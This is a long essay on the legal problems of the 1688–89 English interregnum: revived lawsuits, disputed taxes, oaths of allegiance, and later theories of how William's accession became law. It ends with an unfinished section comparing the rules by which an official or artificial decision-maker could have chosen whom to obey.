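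The treatment of the bishops probably did more harm than the wording about James. Many Scots who supported bishops might have accepted William if he had protected their church. The Claim of Right gave them little hope of that, and they became an important source of support for the Jacobites.

When James landed in Ireland to fight for his kingdoms, the English claim that he had abdicated became harder to believe. This did not weaken the Scottish case for forfeiture, which rested on how he had governed. But the Scots were more exposed on the question of authority. A Jacobite could reply that only a parliament could declare a forfeiture, that only the king could call a parliament, and that in any case no Scottish court could try him.

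## Judges, office-holders and oaths under a disputed crown

English officials had to decide whose orders to follow before either convention had settled James's fate. Magistrates had prisoners to deal with, merchants owed customs on their cargoes, and people with lawsuits needed a court. Once William and Mary took the throne, anyone in public office also had to decide whether to swear allegiance to them while James was still alive.

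### The courts

The central courts at Westminster did most of their business in four terms a year. Hilary term should have ended on 12 February 1689, but it never took place. Judges held royal commissions, which lapsed when a reign ended. Chancery had no Great Seal with which to issue new writs, and James's lord chancellor, George Jeffreys, was in the Tower.

When a court missed a term, its pending cases lapsed, because each had been adjourned to a particular day and the court had not sat on that day. Parliament therefore had to revive every pending suit by statute. *An Act for Reviveing of Actions and Processe lately Depending*, in Statutes of the Realm, moved cases from Hilary term to Easter term, in April, with the same penalties for parties who failed to appear. Chancery had been shut since 10 December and was still closed when Parliament drafted the act. The time between 10 December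 and 12 March did not count towards the deadlines for bringing a lawsuit.

The act also covered crimes, bonds and judgments from the period between 11 December and 13 February. These rules make little sense unless James's reign had ended on 11 December, the day of his first flight, though Parliament did not say that it had. They take no account of the two days he later spent at Whitehall as king.

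Criminal charges needed new wording because they normally gave the year of the king's reign and accused the defendant of breaking the king's peace. For offences during the gap, Parliament let prosecutors use the year of our Lord and write "contra pacem Regni" (against the peace of the kingdom). Courts could punish murder, manslaughter, burglary, perjury and forgery as if the offender had committed them before 11 December. They could punish other crimes only if the suspect was already in custody or on bail by 13 February. A burglar arrested in March could therefore still face trial under the act, but a horse thief could not. Parliament may have wanted to spare people who had joined in the winter's disorder or seized horses and weapons for William. In its next session it also blocked lawsuits against those who had acted to bring him in.

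For local courts, Parliament assumed the opposite. Town courts had gone on giving judgments during the gap, and magistrates had gone on taking bonds payable to King James. Parliament declared the judgments as good as if James "had remained in the Exercise of his Regall Power", and let William and Mary enforce the bonds. The same statute therefore treated James's rule as having ended on 11 December for criminal law but not for the town courts. These were ordinary, harmless legal fictions, because the drafters wrote "as if" and nobody had to believe that James had really been governing in January.

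Prisoners raised a similar problem. The peers had given orders about some of them in December, and James's judges had gone on committing others to prison. Parliament made the judges' committals as valid as if "lawfull Sheriffes or Judges" had carried them out, which comes close to admitting that the committals were not lawful when made. Early in March the Commons also read a bill twice in one day to suspend the Habeas Corpus Act, which let prisoners challenge their detention in court. Isaac Newton, MP for Cambridge University, reported this to the vice-chancellor, John Covel. Turner's *From Sir Isaac Newton to John Covel, D. D.* prints thirteen of Newton's letters from these months.

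Covel ran his own court and wanted to know whether its old cases could continue. Newton answered that they could if the court issued its orders in the university's name, but that every case from James's reign had to start again if it used the king's name. He also told Covel to date leases and bonds by the first year of William and Mary without waiting for an act of Parliament.

By the time the Westminster courts reopened, William was appointing new judges. Holt became chief justice of the King's Bench, Atkyns took charge of the Exchequer court, and Pollexfen soon became chief justice of the Common Pleas. Giles Eyre, another of the Commons' spokesmen at the February conference, also became a judge, while Treby and Somers were soon the crown's chief lawyers. In *Questioning the legality of the Glorious Revolution*, Schroeder reports the legal scholar Richard Kay's argument that such appointments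 and political pressure explain why most judges accepted the settlement. The new judges could hardly reject William's title without rejecting their own commissions, which is relevant to modern theories of official acceptance.

### Taxes

Customs and excise brought in about £1.2 million a year, and Parliament had granted James the customs and half the excise for life. William had appointed officers to collect the customs during the gap between reigns. On 26 February the Commons debated whether anyone still owed these taxes. *Introduction, Part 1* of the Calendar of Treasury Books (1931) reprints the speeches.

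Sir William Pulteney thought the grant had ended with James's reign. Treby and Holt thought it continued because James was still alive, and that the money now belonged to whoever held the crown. Their view was convenient, but it was hard to reconcile with Maynard's argument to the Lords, three weeks earlier, that nobody could inherit James's crown while he lived. It also meant that William would lose much of his income if James died. Sir Robert Howard, who audited the Exchequer's receipts, could not see "how King James abdicated the Crown and not the revenue". He added that the Exchequer was still issuing tallies, its wooden receipts, in the king's name, apparently meaning James's, and that he had prepared an order to change this.

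The uncertainty soon affected tax payments. On 11 March Colonel Birch told the House that people in the country were paying only an excise of 15 pence a barrel. Sir Thomas Lee said that taxpayers had become more doubtful since hearing Pollexfen's opinion. Sir Robert Cotton warned that if the grant had ended with James, officials had been collecting the money wrongfully ever since. Another member, Papillon, proposed an indemnity for the officials.

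The Commons voted to bring in a bill allowing officials to collect, until 24 June, whatever had been lawfully due under Charles II and James. This gave taxpayers and collectors a current statute to rely on and spared the House from deciding what the old one meant. James himself had set an awkward precedent for collecting first and legislating later when he took the customs and excise for more than three months in 1685 before Parliament granted them to him.

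### Lord Preston's peerage

Kay calls the winter of 1688–89 the first true interregnum in English legal history, because the new rulers' settlement included a period without a king or queen. The reviewer of his book in the London Review of Books objects that England had no king after Charles I's execution either. Kay gives the usual legal answer, that Charles II was king throughout. The act on lawsuits supports him, since in 1689 Parliament made rules for the gap rather than pretending that somebody had been reigning. The reviewer also objects that there was no gap because James's son inherited the crown at once, which is harder to answer.

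Schroeder says Kay's final chapter deals partly with people who claimed authority under James. Viscount Preston, a former minister of James's, made such a claim in November 1689. The Earl of Montagu was suing him, and Preston, whose title was Scottish, wanted the privileges of an English peer. He had a patent of peerage from James, dated at Saint-Germain in France on 21 January 1689. According to the Journal of the House of Lords, he told the House that James had granted it "before the Vote of Abdication passed".

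The date made this a clever argument. If James's reign had ended on 11 December, the patent was invalid. But the Convention had never said when James abdicated, and had not met until the day after he signed the patent. If he was king until the two Houses resolved otherwise, he could still create peers on 21 January. The patent was open to objection on grounds of form, since he no longer had the Great Seal. But Nottingham, Rochester and the other supporters of a regency could not easily say that he had lost his title by 21 January, because eight days later they had voted to keep him as king in name.

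The judges advised that Preston's claim was a high misdemeanour. On 12 November the Lords declared the patent void without dissent, although Nottingham and Rochester attended that day (Journal of the House of Lords). The House gave no reasons. It sent Preston to the Tower and ordered the attorney-general, Treby, to prosecute him. Preston then petitioned the Lords, saying he had never meant to offend, and on 27 November they released him and suspended the prosecution (Journal of the House of Lords). As a result, no court ruled on whether James could still act as king in January 1689.

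The Lords' vote mattered to Preston again in January 1691, when the government charged him with treason for plotting to restore James. An English peer would have been tried before the House of Lords, but *The Arraignment &c. of Sir Richard Grahme* describes him as a baronet and a Scottish viscount, and places the hearing at the Old Bailey.

### The statute of 1495

People who served William worried that if James came back, he might treat them as traitors, as Charles II had treated some of his father's enemies. Their best-known protection was a statute from the reign of Henry VII, who had himself taken the crown in battle.

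*The Act 11 Hen. 7 1495* rested on the principle that subjects must serve the king "for the tyme beyng" in his wars. It provided that nobody could be convicted of treason, or lose life, land or goods, for doing so. The protection covered those who attended the king in person and those who served in his wars elsewhere by his command, in England or abroad. The Act also declared any later act to the contrary void.

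The words *de facto* do not appear in the act, but "for the time being" naturally includes a king whose title is disputed. Because Parliament was writing about war, a soldier who fought for William after 13 February 1689 had a good claim to protection, but a judge or customs officer had to argue that the act also covered civil service. The clause cancelling later contrary acts was also weak, because one parliament cannot stop another from changing the law. A restored James could have asked a new parliament to repeal the statute.

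The act also denied its benefit to anyone who should "hereafter declyne" from allegiance. A Jacobite could argue that this excluded John Churchill and the other officers who had deserted James in November. William's supporters would have replied that allegiance was owed to whoever held the throne, so by 1690 disloyalty meant refusing to serve William.

The act of 1495 protected people who served a king, so it was almost useless for the gap before 13 February 1689, when William was only a prince running the government by request. The courts had dealt with a similar problem in 1662, when Sir Henry Vane was tried for treason after serving the republic. Vane argued that the act protected him because he had obeyed the power in possession. The judges rejected this, holding that Charles II had been king in fact as well as in law throughout his exile because nobody else had claimed the title of king.

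On the same reasoning, James was still king in fact in January 1689, even though he was in France. The statute would have protected soldiers who fought for him but not those who served William. To avoid that result, a lawyer had to argue that James had abdicated. The statute could not establish that he had, so officials who had obeyed William before he became king depended on Parliament's later indemnity.

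### Newton's advice to Cambridge

Members of Cambridge University would soon have to swear allegiance to the new monarchs, and many had scruples about it. They had sworn to James, and Cambridge clergymen had long preached that subjects must never resist their king. Newton consulted Sir Robert Sawyer, the university's other MP, and wrote to Covel on 21 February 1689 to help him persuade them to swear.

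Newton set out his argument in three steps, which Turner prints in full.

1. An oath of allegiance promises only the obedience that the law requires. If it promised more, subjects would be slaves and the king absolute.
2. When the legal duty ends, the duty under the oath therefore ends too. Otherwise the oath could force people to break the law.
3. The law now required allegiance to William, because the treason statute of 1352 protected a king in possession even if he had no right to the throne.

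For the third step, Newton cited Hale, who had written that treason against a king *de facto* remained punishable even if the rightful heir later recovered the crown. Sawyer assured Newton that this had been "the constant sense of the law". On that view, anyone who took up arms for James against William was a traitor, whoever had the better title. The advice was valuable because Sawyer had just opposed turning the Convention into a parliament. He could accept William as king under treason law without accepting that the Convention had any right to make him king.

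Newton reasoned well about the treason statute. Treason is a breach of allegiance, so if subjects can commit it against a king in possession, they must owe him some kind of allegiance. He was wrong about another statute, which he dated to Henry VII's first year. He thought it made it treason to fight a king *de facto*, even on behalf of the rightful heir, and gave Richard III as his example. Henry's first parliament had instead condemned men who fought *for* Richard. The act of 1495 later protected men who fought for a king *de facto*, but did not make their opponents traitors.

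He ended by using Cambridge's own principles against the doubters. Even if the Convention had done wrong, he wrote, what it had done still stood, and scholars who believed in passive obedience should obey their superiors and not judge them.

### The old and new oaths

The oath that Newton was defending was much shorter than the one it replaced.

| | Oath of allegiance, 1606 | Oath of allegiance, 1689 |
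|---|---|---|
| The monarch's title | The king is "lawful and rightful" | Not mentioned |
| Who receives allegiance | The king, "his heirs and successors" | William and Mary |
| What the person promises | True allegiance, and defence against all conspiracies | To "be faithful and bear true allegiance" |
| Release from the oath | Neither the pope nor anyone else can grant it | Not mentioned |

The Houses left out "lawful and rightful", so people could promise obedience without saying that William had a right to the crown. Someone could believe that James was still the rightful king and swear to William as the king in possession. Nottingham, who had wanted an oath that men like himself could take, swore it and served as William's secretary of state. The oath also did not mention heirs, so nobody had to promise anything about who would reign next.

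Some people thought this distinction dishonest. The new oath still included "true allegiance", the words they had used to James, and they did not see how a person could owe true allegiance to two rival kings. Others disliked that the government would treat every oath as support for William's title, whatever the person swearing it privately meant.

William's supporters later regretted the gap in the wording. In 1696, after a plot to assassinate William, members of Parliament drew up an Association calling him "rightful and lawful" king. Nottingham was among those who objected. An act of 1702 then required office-holders to swear that the monarch's title was lawful and to renounce James's son.

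In 1689 it was not clear at first who would have to take the oaths. On 16 March Newton told Covel that the bill applied only to people taking up new posts, and said he had checked this with its drafter. He later reported that the Lords had put that bill aside for a "more severe" one. In the final act, Parliament required existing clergy and fellows of colleges to swear by 1 August 1689 or face suspension. Those who still refused six months later lost their posts.

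### Arguments for swearing

Historians call the resulting flood of pamphlets the Allegiance Controversy. Most of the writers argued that a conscientious person could take the oath, but they disagreed about why.

Newton's letter is a clear example of the argument from possession, which let people swear without passing judgement on James or the Convention. But the old oath had included a promise to defend the king against attempts on his "crown and dignity". If allegiance ended whenever such an attempt succeeded, the promise no longer bound his subjects once he had been overthrown, when he most needed their help. Newton's argument would also have required Cambridge to return its allegiance to James if he had retaken London.

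Charles Blount argued in *King William and Queen Mary Conquerors* (1693) that William had won James's rights by fighting a just war against him, without conquering the English people. This appealed to Tories because subjects could submit to a foreign victor without having rebelled. But William had promised in 1688 that he did not intend a conquest, and a conqueror might claim to rule free of the existing laws. The Commons objected to the argument and ordered the common hangman to burn the pamphlet.

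Others saw the hand of God in William's success. A pamphlet of April 1689, *Reflections upon the Late Great Revolution*, opened by applying the psalmist's words "This is the Lord's doing" to the revolution. Scholars long attributed it to Daniel Defoe, but Clark, in *Defoe, Dissent, and Early Whig Ideology*, argues that he did not write it. The best-known argument from providence came from William Sherlock, a London clergyman who had at first refused the oath. In *The Case of the Allegiance Due to Soveraign Powers* (1691), he argued that God sets up and removes kings, and that subjects must obey a new ruler once his government is thoroughly settled. Sherlock's critics replied that God also lets thieves succeed, and that the same reasoning would have required royalists to obey Cromwell. They also noted that he had changed his mind after William defeated James at the Battle of the Boyne, and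 that he soon became dean of St Paul's.

John Locke used contract theory to defend William in the *Two Treatises of Government*, which he published anonymously in late 1689. He hoped to establish William's title "in the consent of the people". He argued that a king who used his power against the laws broke the trust on which he held it, and that the people could then set up a new government. This gave people a reason to think William rightful, which the oath did not require them to believe. But to accept the argument they had to judge their king, and many clergymen had signed a declaration that resistance was unlawful on any pretence. And if the people could judge James, Jacobites could claim the same right to judge William. Clark points out that Locke's book was less important at the time than its later fame suggests.

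These arguments were hard to reconcile. James had not abdicated if William had conquered him, and there was no need to rely on William's bare possession of the throne if the people had lawfully replaced James. But the new oath included no statement of title, so people who held any of the four views could take it.

### Those who refused

Archbishop Sancroft and eight other bishops refused the oath, as did about 400 of the roughly 10,000 lower clergy. They became known as non-jurors, from the Latin for "swear". Three of the bishops died before the final deadline, and the other six lost their posts. Five of the nine had been among the seven bishops whom James prosecuted in 1688, which embarrassed the government. *A Letter to a Bishop Concerning the Present Settlement*, printed in June 1689 with Shrewsbury's licence, called it "a great unhappiness" that men who had so recently suffered for the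 Protestant religion would not accept the new settlement.

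## How later lawyers have explained the change of king

Later lawyers tried to explain how a country that respected its laws had changed its king. They often merged three questions: whether the change was lawful when the Convention made it, whether the settlement is law now, and whether the change was justified. These questions can have different answers, so someone could think that the Convention broke the law for good reasons and that its settlement later became law anyway.

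### The Sacheverell trial

In 1689 the two Houses said that James had abdicated, so they did not have to say that anyone had resisted him. In 1709 a clergyman named Henry Sacheverell preached that resistance was illegal "upon any pretence whatsoever", and condemned people who called the Revolution an example of it. The Commons impeached him, and his prosecutors defended the Revolution as justified resistance to an oppressive king. Richard Kay points out, in a passage quoted in The North American Anglican's *Book Review*, that Sacheverell's account was the one that had prevailed at the time of the Revolution.

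Each side then narrowed its position. Some of the prosecutors said they were defending only what had been absolutely necessary in 1688. Sacheverell's lawyers said his rule contained an implied exception for emergencies of that kind. Neither side identified a law that settled when such an emergency existed or who could declare one.

### Blackstone: a judgment that binds posterity

Blackstone argued that the nation, acting through the two Houses, could declare that James had abdicated. In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), he called the abdication and the vacant throne "an entirely new case in politics". The change of king was "the act of the nation alone", done in the belief that there was no king, rather than a change to the succession made by king and Parliament in the usual way. Blackstone thought the facts about James's conduct were well known. The Convention had to decide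 whether they amounted to an abdication, and whether it excluded James's heirs too, because no other tribunal on earth could judge between a society and its ruler.

Blackstone treated the Convention's decision like the final judgment of a court. He argued that the Convention had "a competent jurisdiction", so later generations could study its reasons for "instruction or amusement" but had a duty to accept the result. He believed that the settlement was just, but chose not to rest it on justice, since anyone who thought it unjust might then claim a right to revolt. Revolt was a practical concern, as a Jacobite army had marched as far as Derby only twenty years earlier.

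Blackstone argued that the throne was already vacant when the Convention met, so its members had to meet without royal writs or not at all. He also explained why the rest of the law had survived. The Convention found only that James had tried to subvert the constitution. If James had succeeded, Blackstone thought, England would have reached the total dissolution of government that Locke described, and all existing laws, ranks and property rights would have ended. Instead, the office of king continued without a holder.

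Blackstone's argument has a serious weakness, which he came close to stating. He conceded that if the throne had been full, the meeting "would not have been regular". The Convention therefore had jurisdiction only if the throne was vacant, and his main authority for the vacancy was the Convention's own resolution. He told posterity not to reopen that resolution, which put the one fact on which the Convention's jurisdiction depended beyond challenge. His defence of the 1660 assembly weakens his argument further. He excused that assembly's lack of royal writs partly because the king, "who alone had a right to object", had waived his objection, whereas in 1689 James objected repeatedly and in print.

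Blackstone also kept the precedent narrow. A future king would vacate the throne if he broke the original contract, violated the fundamental laws and left the kingdom. Blackstone would not say whether one or two of these would be enough. He thought English law provided no remedy against a tyrant who stayed in the kingdom, and people would have to rely on society's "inherent (though latent) powers". The Scots had gone further, since their case against James did not depend on his having left.

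### Price and Burke

Richard Price, a dissenting minister, preached *A Discourse on the Love of our Country* in 1789, at a service marking the Revolution's anniversary. He said the Revolution rested on liberty of conscience, the right to resist abuses of power, and the people's right to choose their rulers, "to cashier them for misconduct" and to design their own government. Without these principles, he said, it would have been "not a revolution, but a rebellion". He called George III almost the only lawful king in the world, because no other king owed his crown to the people's choice.

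For Price, a king's title was lawful only if it was justified, whatever his country's laws said about inheritance. This gave him a clear answer to the Jacobites but made the Convention awkward to defend. Later in the same sermon he complained that representation in Parliament was grossly unequal, and said that a government without representation was "nothing but an usurpation". The Convention's members had won their seats under the same customary franchise, mostly without a contest, so it is doubtful by Price's standard that the people chose William.

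Edmund Burke, a Whig politician, replied to Price in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790; reprinted in *Select Works of Edmund Burke, vol. 2*). Burke said that George III held the crown by a fixed rule of succession, not by anyone's vote. He added that if Price meant only that somebody had once chosen one of the king's predecessors, the same was true of every dynasty. In the preface to his fourth edition, Price said he would not spend time answering his critics. He corrected Burke's claim that he had celebrated the violence at Versailles in October 1789, but did not defend his own reading of 1689.

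Burke described William's accession as "a small and a temporary deviation" from hereditary order and an "act of necessity". He argued that nobody should draw a general rule from a law made in a special case for one person. In his view, 1689 was the time for the nation to declare that it wanted elected kings, if it ever had, and it carefully avoided doing so. The Houses thanked God that William and Mary reigned "on the throne of their ancestors". They copied phrases from the acts recognising Elizabeth I and James I, and promised for themselves and their descendants to uphold the new line. Burke admired them for drawing "a politic, well-wrought veil" over anything that might weaken hereditary right.

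Edmund Burke admitted that the nation had the power to do much more than replace the king, and could even have abolished the monarchy. But he thought a supreme power was not morally entitled to do everything it was able to do. He argued that necessity justified replacing only the part of the constitution that had failed, and that the Lords and Commons, which were undamaged, had to carry out the repair.

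Burke was right that the Houses had avoided claiming a general right to elect kings, but he treated the Declaration of Rights and the Bill of Rights as one document. The thanksgiving and the promise he quoted come from the Bill, which Parliament passed ten months after the Convention offered William and Mary the crown. He was also wrong that most members of both parties had at first meant to crown Mary alone. Only Danby's followers had pressed for that, and the Commons had insisted that the throne was vacant.

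Burke's own principles raise a greater difficulty. He wrote that a king may abdicate for himself but "cannot abdicate for the monarchy". Clarendon and Pembroke had said much the same in 1689, and concluded that James's crown had passed to his heir. If they were right, necessity had to justify permanently excluding the infant prince and his descendants, as well as promoting William. Blackstone, who was no radical, wrote that the old line of succession had "ended at once" after more than six hundred years. Burke could reply only that the new line came from the same family and was still hereditary.

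### Maitland: a revolution outside the law

F. W. Maitland, the historian of English law, told his Cambridge students in the 1880s that a lawyer would find it very hard to deny that a revolution had taken place. The parliaments that met in 1327 and 1399, when Edward II and Richard II lost their thrones, had at least been summoned by writs in the king's name under the Great Seal, whereas a foreign prince had called the Convention. So even if a parliament could depose one king and choose another, the Convention was not a parliament. Maitland thought that no later statute, including the act of 1690, could cure this defect. He said that if the Revolution had failed, the crown could lawfully have executed the Revolution's leaders as traitors.

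Maitland insisted that he was not arguing for the Jacobites. He thought the Revolution was necessary and that its leaders had managed it wisely, including by making it look as much like a legal proceeding as they could. Price had merged the question of whether the change of king was lawful with the question of whether it was justified. Maitland separated them and concluded that the change was unlawful but justified.

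Maitland did not explain how the Convention's statutes had become law. He treated the civil war ordinances as void because no king had assented to them, and said that no lawyer would rely on them. But he included the Convention's statutes in his description of the constitution of 1702, even though he thought William's assent to them had also been defective. If neither set of laws had valid royal assent, something else must explain why lawyers rejected the ordinances and accepted the statutes.

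### Kay and Sedley on the use of legal forms

Kay's book on the Revolution discusses the legal forms that Maitland had praised in passing. In a long review of the book, *The Glorious Revolution and the Rule of Recognition* (2013), the law professor James Allan quotes Kay's view that by 1688 nearly everyone knew that "contempt for the law could lead to disaster". According to the review, people remembered the civil war and the republic, so they preferred "the apparently legal over the openly revolutionary" whenever they could.

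According to Schroeder, Kay says that the revolutionaries "faked" it when they reconciled their actions with the constitution. Kay does not claim that the change of king was lawful, but he thinks that their respect for the constitution was sincere, and considers calling the event a "legal revolution". In a summary of the book, he says that revolutionaries often invoke the law instead of rejecting it, and that 1689 is the clearest example.

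Keeping to legal forms was useful because everyone with land, a debt to collect or a lawsuit in progress relied on law made under earlier kings. The Convention presented the change of king as an application of old rules, and so avoided suggesting that any other rule had lapsed. Parliament's act to revive lawsuits followed the same policy.

Stephen Sedley, the retired appeal judge who reviewed Kay's book for the London Review of Books, finds its emphasis on continuity puzzling. He argues that 1689 was revolutionary because it broke legal continuity. The existing law could not settle whether Parliament could depose a king, or whether an assembly summoned without royal writs could replace one, so "a new legal order was needed". Unlike the men who tried Charles I in 1649, those of 1689 pretended otherwise, but in Sedley's view they failed.

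Sedley sees the real continuity as political. The republic's written constitution of 1653 required Parliament's consent for taxing people or suspending laws, as the Bill of Rights later did. The republic had also given judges security of tenure, which they regained under William's Act of Settlement. For Sedley, 1689 completed a transfer of power to Parliament that the Restoration had interrupted. Edward VIII's abdication in 1936 needed an act of Parliament to take effect.

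Sedley and Kay disagree less about legality than Sedley implies. Both think the Convention acted unlawfully, and Kay is more interested in what members gained by pretending otherwise. The republic is a better argument against Kay, because its leaders openly abolished the monarchy yet kept courts running and set up a commission under Sir Matthew Hale to reform the law. A government could evidently keep most ordinary law in force without pretending that nothing had changed.

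The republic's laws did not outlast it, which supports Kay's argument. After 1660 Charles II's government burned the republic's legislation in Westminster Hall, and then had to validate the civil marriages and court judgments of the previous years. The old printed collection of statutes jumps from 1641 to 1660. The Convention's acts remained in force, but their legal wording may have had little to do with their survival, because James, unlike Charles II, never returned to England. If James had won at the Boyne and retaken London, he would probably have treated William's statutes as his brother had treated the republic's.

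### The rule of recognition

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offered a way to explain why one set of laws survived and the other did not. He asked how anyone can tell which rules are law. A court can justify a town's by-law by citing the statute that authorised it. It can justify the statute by showing that the Commons and Lords passed it and the monarch assented. But the court has no higher statute to cite to explain why that procedure makes law.

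Hart answered that judges and other officials share a practice of treating whatever passes this test as law. He called the test the rule of recognition. Grant, in *Unconstitutional Interpretation*, describes such rules as a legal system's most fundamental, unwritten rules, which validate all the others. Nothing validates the rule of recognition itself, which exists because officials use it and changes when their practice does.

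In *Constitutional Change and the Rule of Recognition*, Barczentewicz (2019) argues that rules of recognition are a kind of custom, so they can change in ways that no earlier law permitted. He argues that nobody can hold a legal power to alter them, and he calls the powers people sometimes pretend to have "pious fictions".

The theory fits 1689 well. In the autumn of 1688, officials recognised statutes made by a hereditary king with Houses he had summoned. A few years later, they also recognised statutes made by William and Mary with the Convention. No rule had authorised this change, which happened as judges accepted William's commissions, customs officers paid him the revenue, and courts enforced the new statutes. Allan reads Kay's book partly as applied legal philosophy of this sort. He remarks that people keep making legal arguments during the "bootstrap operations" at the start of a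 new regime, and pretend there is continuity even though hardly anyone believes it.

On Hart's view, the act of February 1689 could not make itself valid, so the documents alone remain circular. But the act gave officials a text they could agree to treat as law, and they treated it as law. Officials had also applied the wartime ordinances, but stopped after 1660. This explains the difference that Maitland left open, and it would have given the judge in *Hall v Hall* a reason to reject the litigant's argument.

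The theory is weaker on who counts as an official. William chose his own judges, so their acceptance of his title was partly his own doing. It seems that a usurper with enough loyal judges could make his own orders law. Hart could reply that he was describing what law is, not telling people to obey it. Another answer, from Barczentewicz, is that the practice of ordinary subjects also helps to ground the law. William could not appoint the taxpayers as he did the judges, but in March 1689 some of them were paying only part of the excise, and a year later peers were still arguing over whether the Convention's acts "were" laws. A practice that spreads gradually has no exact starting date, and Hart's theory cannot settle whether anyone was right to join it.

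### Kershaw: royal powers made anew

In *Revolutionary Amnesia and the Delegated Nature of Prerogative Power* (2020), the law professor David Kershaw argues that the break of 1689 should still affect the courts. He writes about the prerogative, the powers that the crown, now usually acting through ministers, can use without a statute. In the standard account, which the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey made famous, these are ancient royal powers that Parliament has not yet taken away. Kershaw argues instead that James's powers never reached William, and that the Convention created new ones.

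Kershaw starts from the old idea that a king had two bodies, one mortal and one official. The official body, or "Dignity", held the royal powers and worked rather like a company. It passed to a new holder only under its own rules of hereditary succession. Kershaw gives three reasons why the Convention did not follow those rules.

1. It treated the throne as vacant, ignored the claim of James's son and made William king out of turn.
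2. The Houses had no power to change the succession or transfer the Dignity by themselves.
3. The Convention was not a parliament.

He compares the Convention to a group of outsiders who name a new chairman of Shell. Their nominee has whatever powers the group can give him, but none that come from Shell. In his view, James's powers lapsed, or lay dormant until James or his heir returned. William and Mary had powers that looked much the same, but these came from the Convention, through the Bill of Rights. The abstract of the published article, *Revolutionary amnesia and the nature of prerogative power*, calls today's prerogative "a grander form of statutorily delegated power".

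This matters because judges can check whether someone has used a delegated power for its proper purpose. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that Boris Johnson's government had unlawfully prorogued, or suspended, Parliament. Kershaw thinks the judges could have reached that result more simply, because if Parliament delegated the power to prorogue, ministers could not use it to undermine Parliament without its express consent.

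Kershaw anticipates the objection that England had replaced kings irregularly before. He answers that a new legal order may have succeeded the old one on those occasions too, while keeping most of its laws.

William did not assent to the Bill of Rights until December 1689. By then he had used royal powers for ten months to appoint judges, declare war on France and assent to other statutes. He could not have received those powers from an act that needed his assent. They could have come from the Declaration of Rights in February, but that was not a statute, and in Kershaw's view the body that made it was not yet a parliament.

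Kershaw's evidence of what members thought is also mixed. He quotes Lord Falkland, who wanted to consider "what powers we ought to give the Crown" before deciding who should wear it. But Falkland was arguing for new limits that the Commons soon dropped, and Sacheverell, the Whig MP, denied that the Declaration of Rights contained any. Parliament declared in the Bill of Rights that the royal powers were "most fully, rightfully, and intirely invested" in William and Mary. Kershaw can read this as a grant, but Burke read it as recognition of an existing right, since Parliament had taken the language from Tudor statutes.

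Even if Kershaw is right about 1689, the prerogative is not necessarily a delegated power today. The Supreme Court said in the 2019 case that prerogative powers are not derived from statute, and courts have regularly followed Dicey on the point. If the practice of officials could turn the Convention's irregular acts into law, it could also have turned delegated powers into original ones.

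## Whom a law-deferring system would have obeyed, date by date

Hart's theory explains how the Convention's acts could become law once officials accepted them, but it is less useful to an official who has to act before the others have decided. A law-deferring system is a decision-maker, human or artificial, built to follow lawful authority instead of its own view of who ought to rule. In the winter of 1688–89, it would have had to decide what counted as lawful authority while MPs, judges and bishops were still arguing about it.

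### Four rules

An official could have followed any of these rules:

- Title: obey the person whose right to the crown has come down by law without a break.
- Possession: obey whoever actually controls the government.
- Institutions: obey whoever the surviving public bodies and officials recognise.
- Settled duties: carry on with work that nobody disputes, and refuse any order that depends on contested authority.

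Archbishop Sancroft and the other non-jurors came close to following title, and Newton's advice to Cambridge relied on possession. The magistrates who kept taking bonds payable to King James followed something like the rule of settled duties. The table shows whom an official in London would have obeyed on each date.

| Date | Title | Possession | Institutions | Settled duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
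| 12 December 1688 | James | No king. The peers hold London and William is approaching. | The peers at Whitehall | Do routine work and refuse the peers' new orders. |
| 17 December | James | James until late evening, then William | James | Obey James's routine orders. |
| 1 January 1689 | James | William, but not as king | William, as caretaker | Do routine work and refuse William's new orders. |
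| 1 February | James | William, but not as king | William, as caretaker. The Houses disagree about the throne. | Do routine work and take no side on the throne. |
| 13 February | James | William and Mary | William and Mary | Do routine work and refuse a new allegiance. |
| 23 February | James | William and Mary | William and Mary, with the new Parliament | Refuse duties that rest only on the new Parliament's acts. |
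| After April 1690 | James | William and Mary | William and Mary | Obey William and Mary, if the dispute counts as over. |

The four rules agree only on 17 December, and then only until Dutch troops reached Whitehall that night.

### Title never reaches William

James was alive and had not formally resigned on any of the seven dates, so an official who followed legal title would have obeyed him throughout. An official who accepted Dolben's argument that the king's flight was a demise would have obeyed the infant prince, or Mary if he thought the prince an impostor. Pembroke's plan to proclaim the lawful heir led to the same two people. William came after both Mary and Anne in the succession, and Anne outlived him, so he would never have inherited. When James died in 1701, his claim passed to his son.

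Under this rule, officials could also know who was king and still have no orders to follow. On 12 December officials in London did not know where James was. Later he could write from France, but he had thrown away the Great Seal, which normally authenticated his formal commands. An official who insisted on seeing the seal to protect the rightful king would have obeyed nobody until William and Mary had a new one, and would then have obeyed them, as he would have obeyed anyone else who could have a seal engraved.

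### Possession gives no king for seven weeks

Between James's final departure on 23 December and the proclamation of 13 February, nobody in England was acting as king. Richard Hampden, who opened the February conference for the Commons, used this against the Lords. *The Debate at Large* reports him as saying that if someone had filled the throne, the people would have learned it from "some Public Royal Act". No such act had appeared. An official who wanted to obey a king in possession therefore had none, and the statute of 1495 did not protect him because it covered only those who served a king.

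The official could instead have obeyed whoever held power, with or without a crown. From 18 December that was William. But this rule makes the official's duty depend on which soldiers are guarding the palace, and it gives every claimant a reason to seize the capital and the treasury before anyone can discuss his title. It also varies by place. In the spring of 1690, it would have had officials in London obey William and those in Dublin obey James, who held the city until July.

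### The institutions disagreed

A system that followed the institutions would have obeyed William and Mary on 13 February, when both Houses offered them the crown. On 1 February it would have had no monarch to obey, because the Commons held that the throne was vacant and the Lords denied it. The Houses did not agree until 6 February.

Before the Convention met, the official also had to choose which institution to obey, because there was no House of Commons and the central courts were not sitting. From 21 December William decided which groups to consult, and his letters summoned the Convention. By then, the institutions were no longer fully independent of William, who held power, though they could still refuse him, as the peers who voted for a regency did.

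### Refusing to choose

Sticking to settled duties seems the most modest course. Many local officials did roughly this, and Parliament later upheld their work. But it can be hard to decide which duties are settled. Guarding a convicted burglar was routine, unlike guarding a man James had imprisoned for political reasons. Some duties also stopped being settled as the crisis went on, because the commissions and grants behind them depended on the king's reign.

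Refusing to act also helped one side or the other, depending on the official's job, so two officials could follow the same rule in good faith and help opposite sides. A tax collector who withheld money from William made it harder for him to pay his troops. A soldier who would not fight for either side in early December made it easier for William to reach London. A Chancery clerk who stopped work because nobody could seal a writ helped James.

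### An order to pay over the customs

Suppose that a customs collector in the port of London is holding £1,000 when an order arrives to pay it over.

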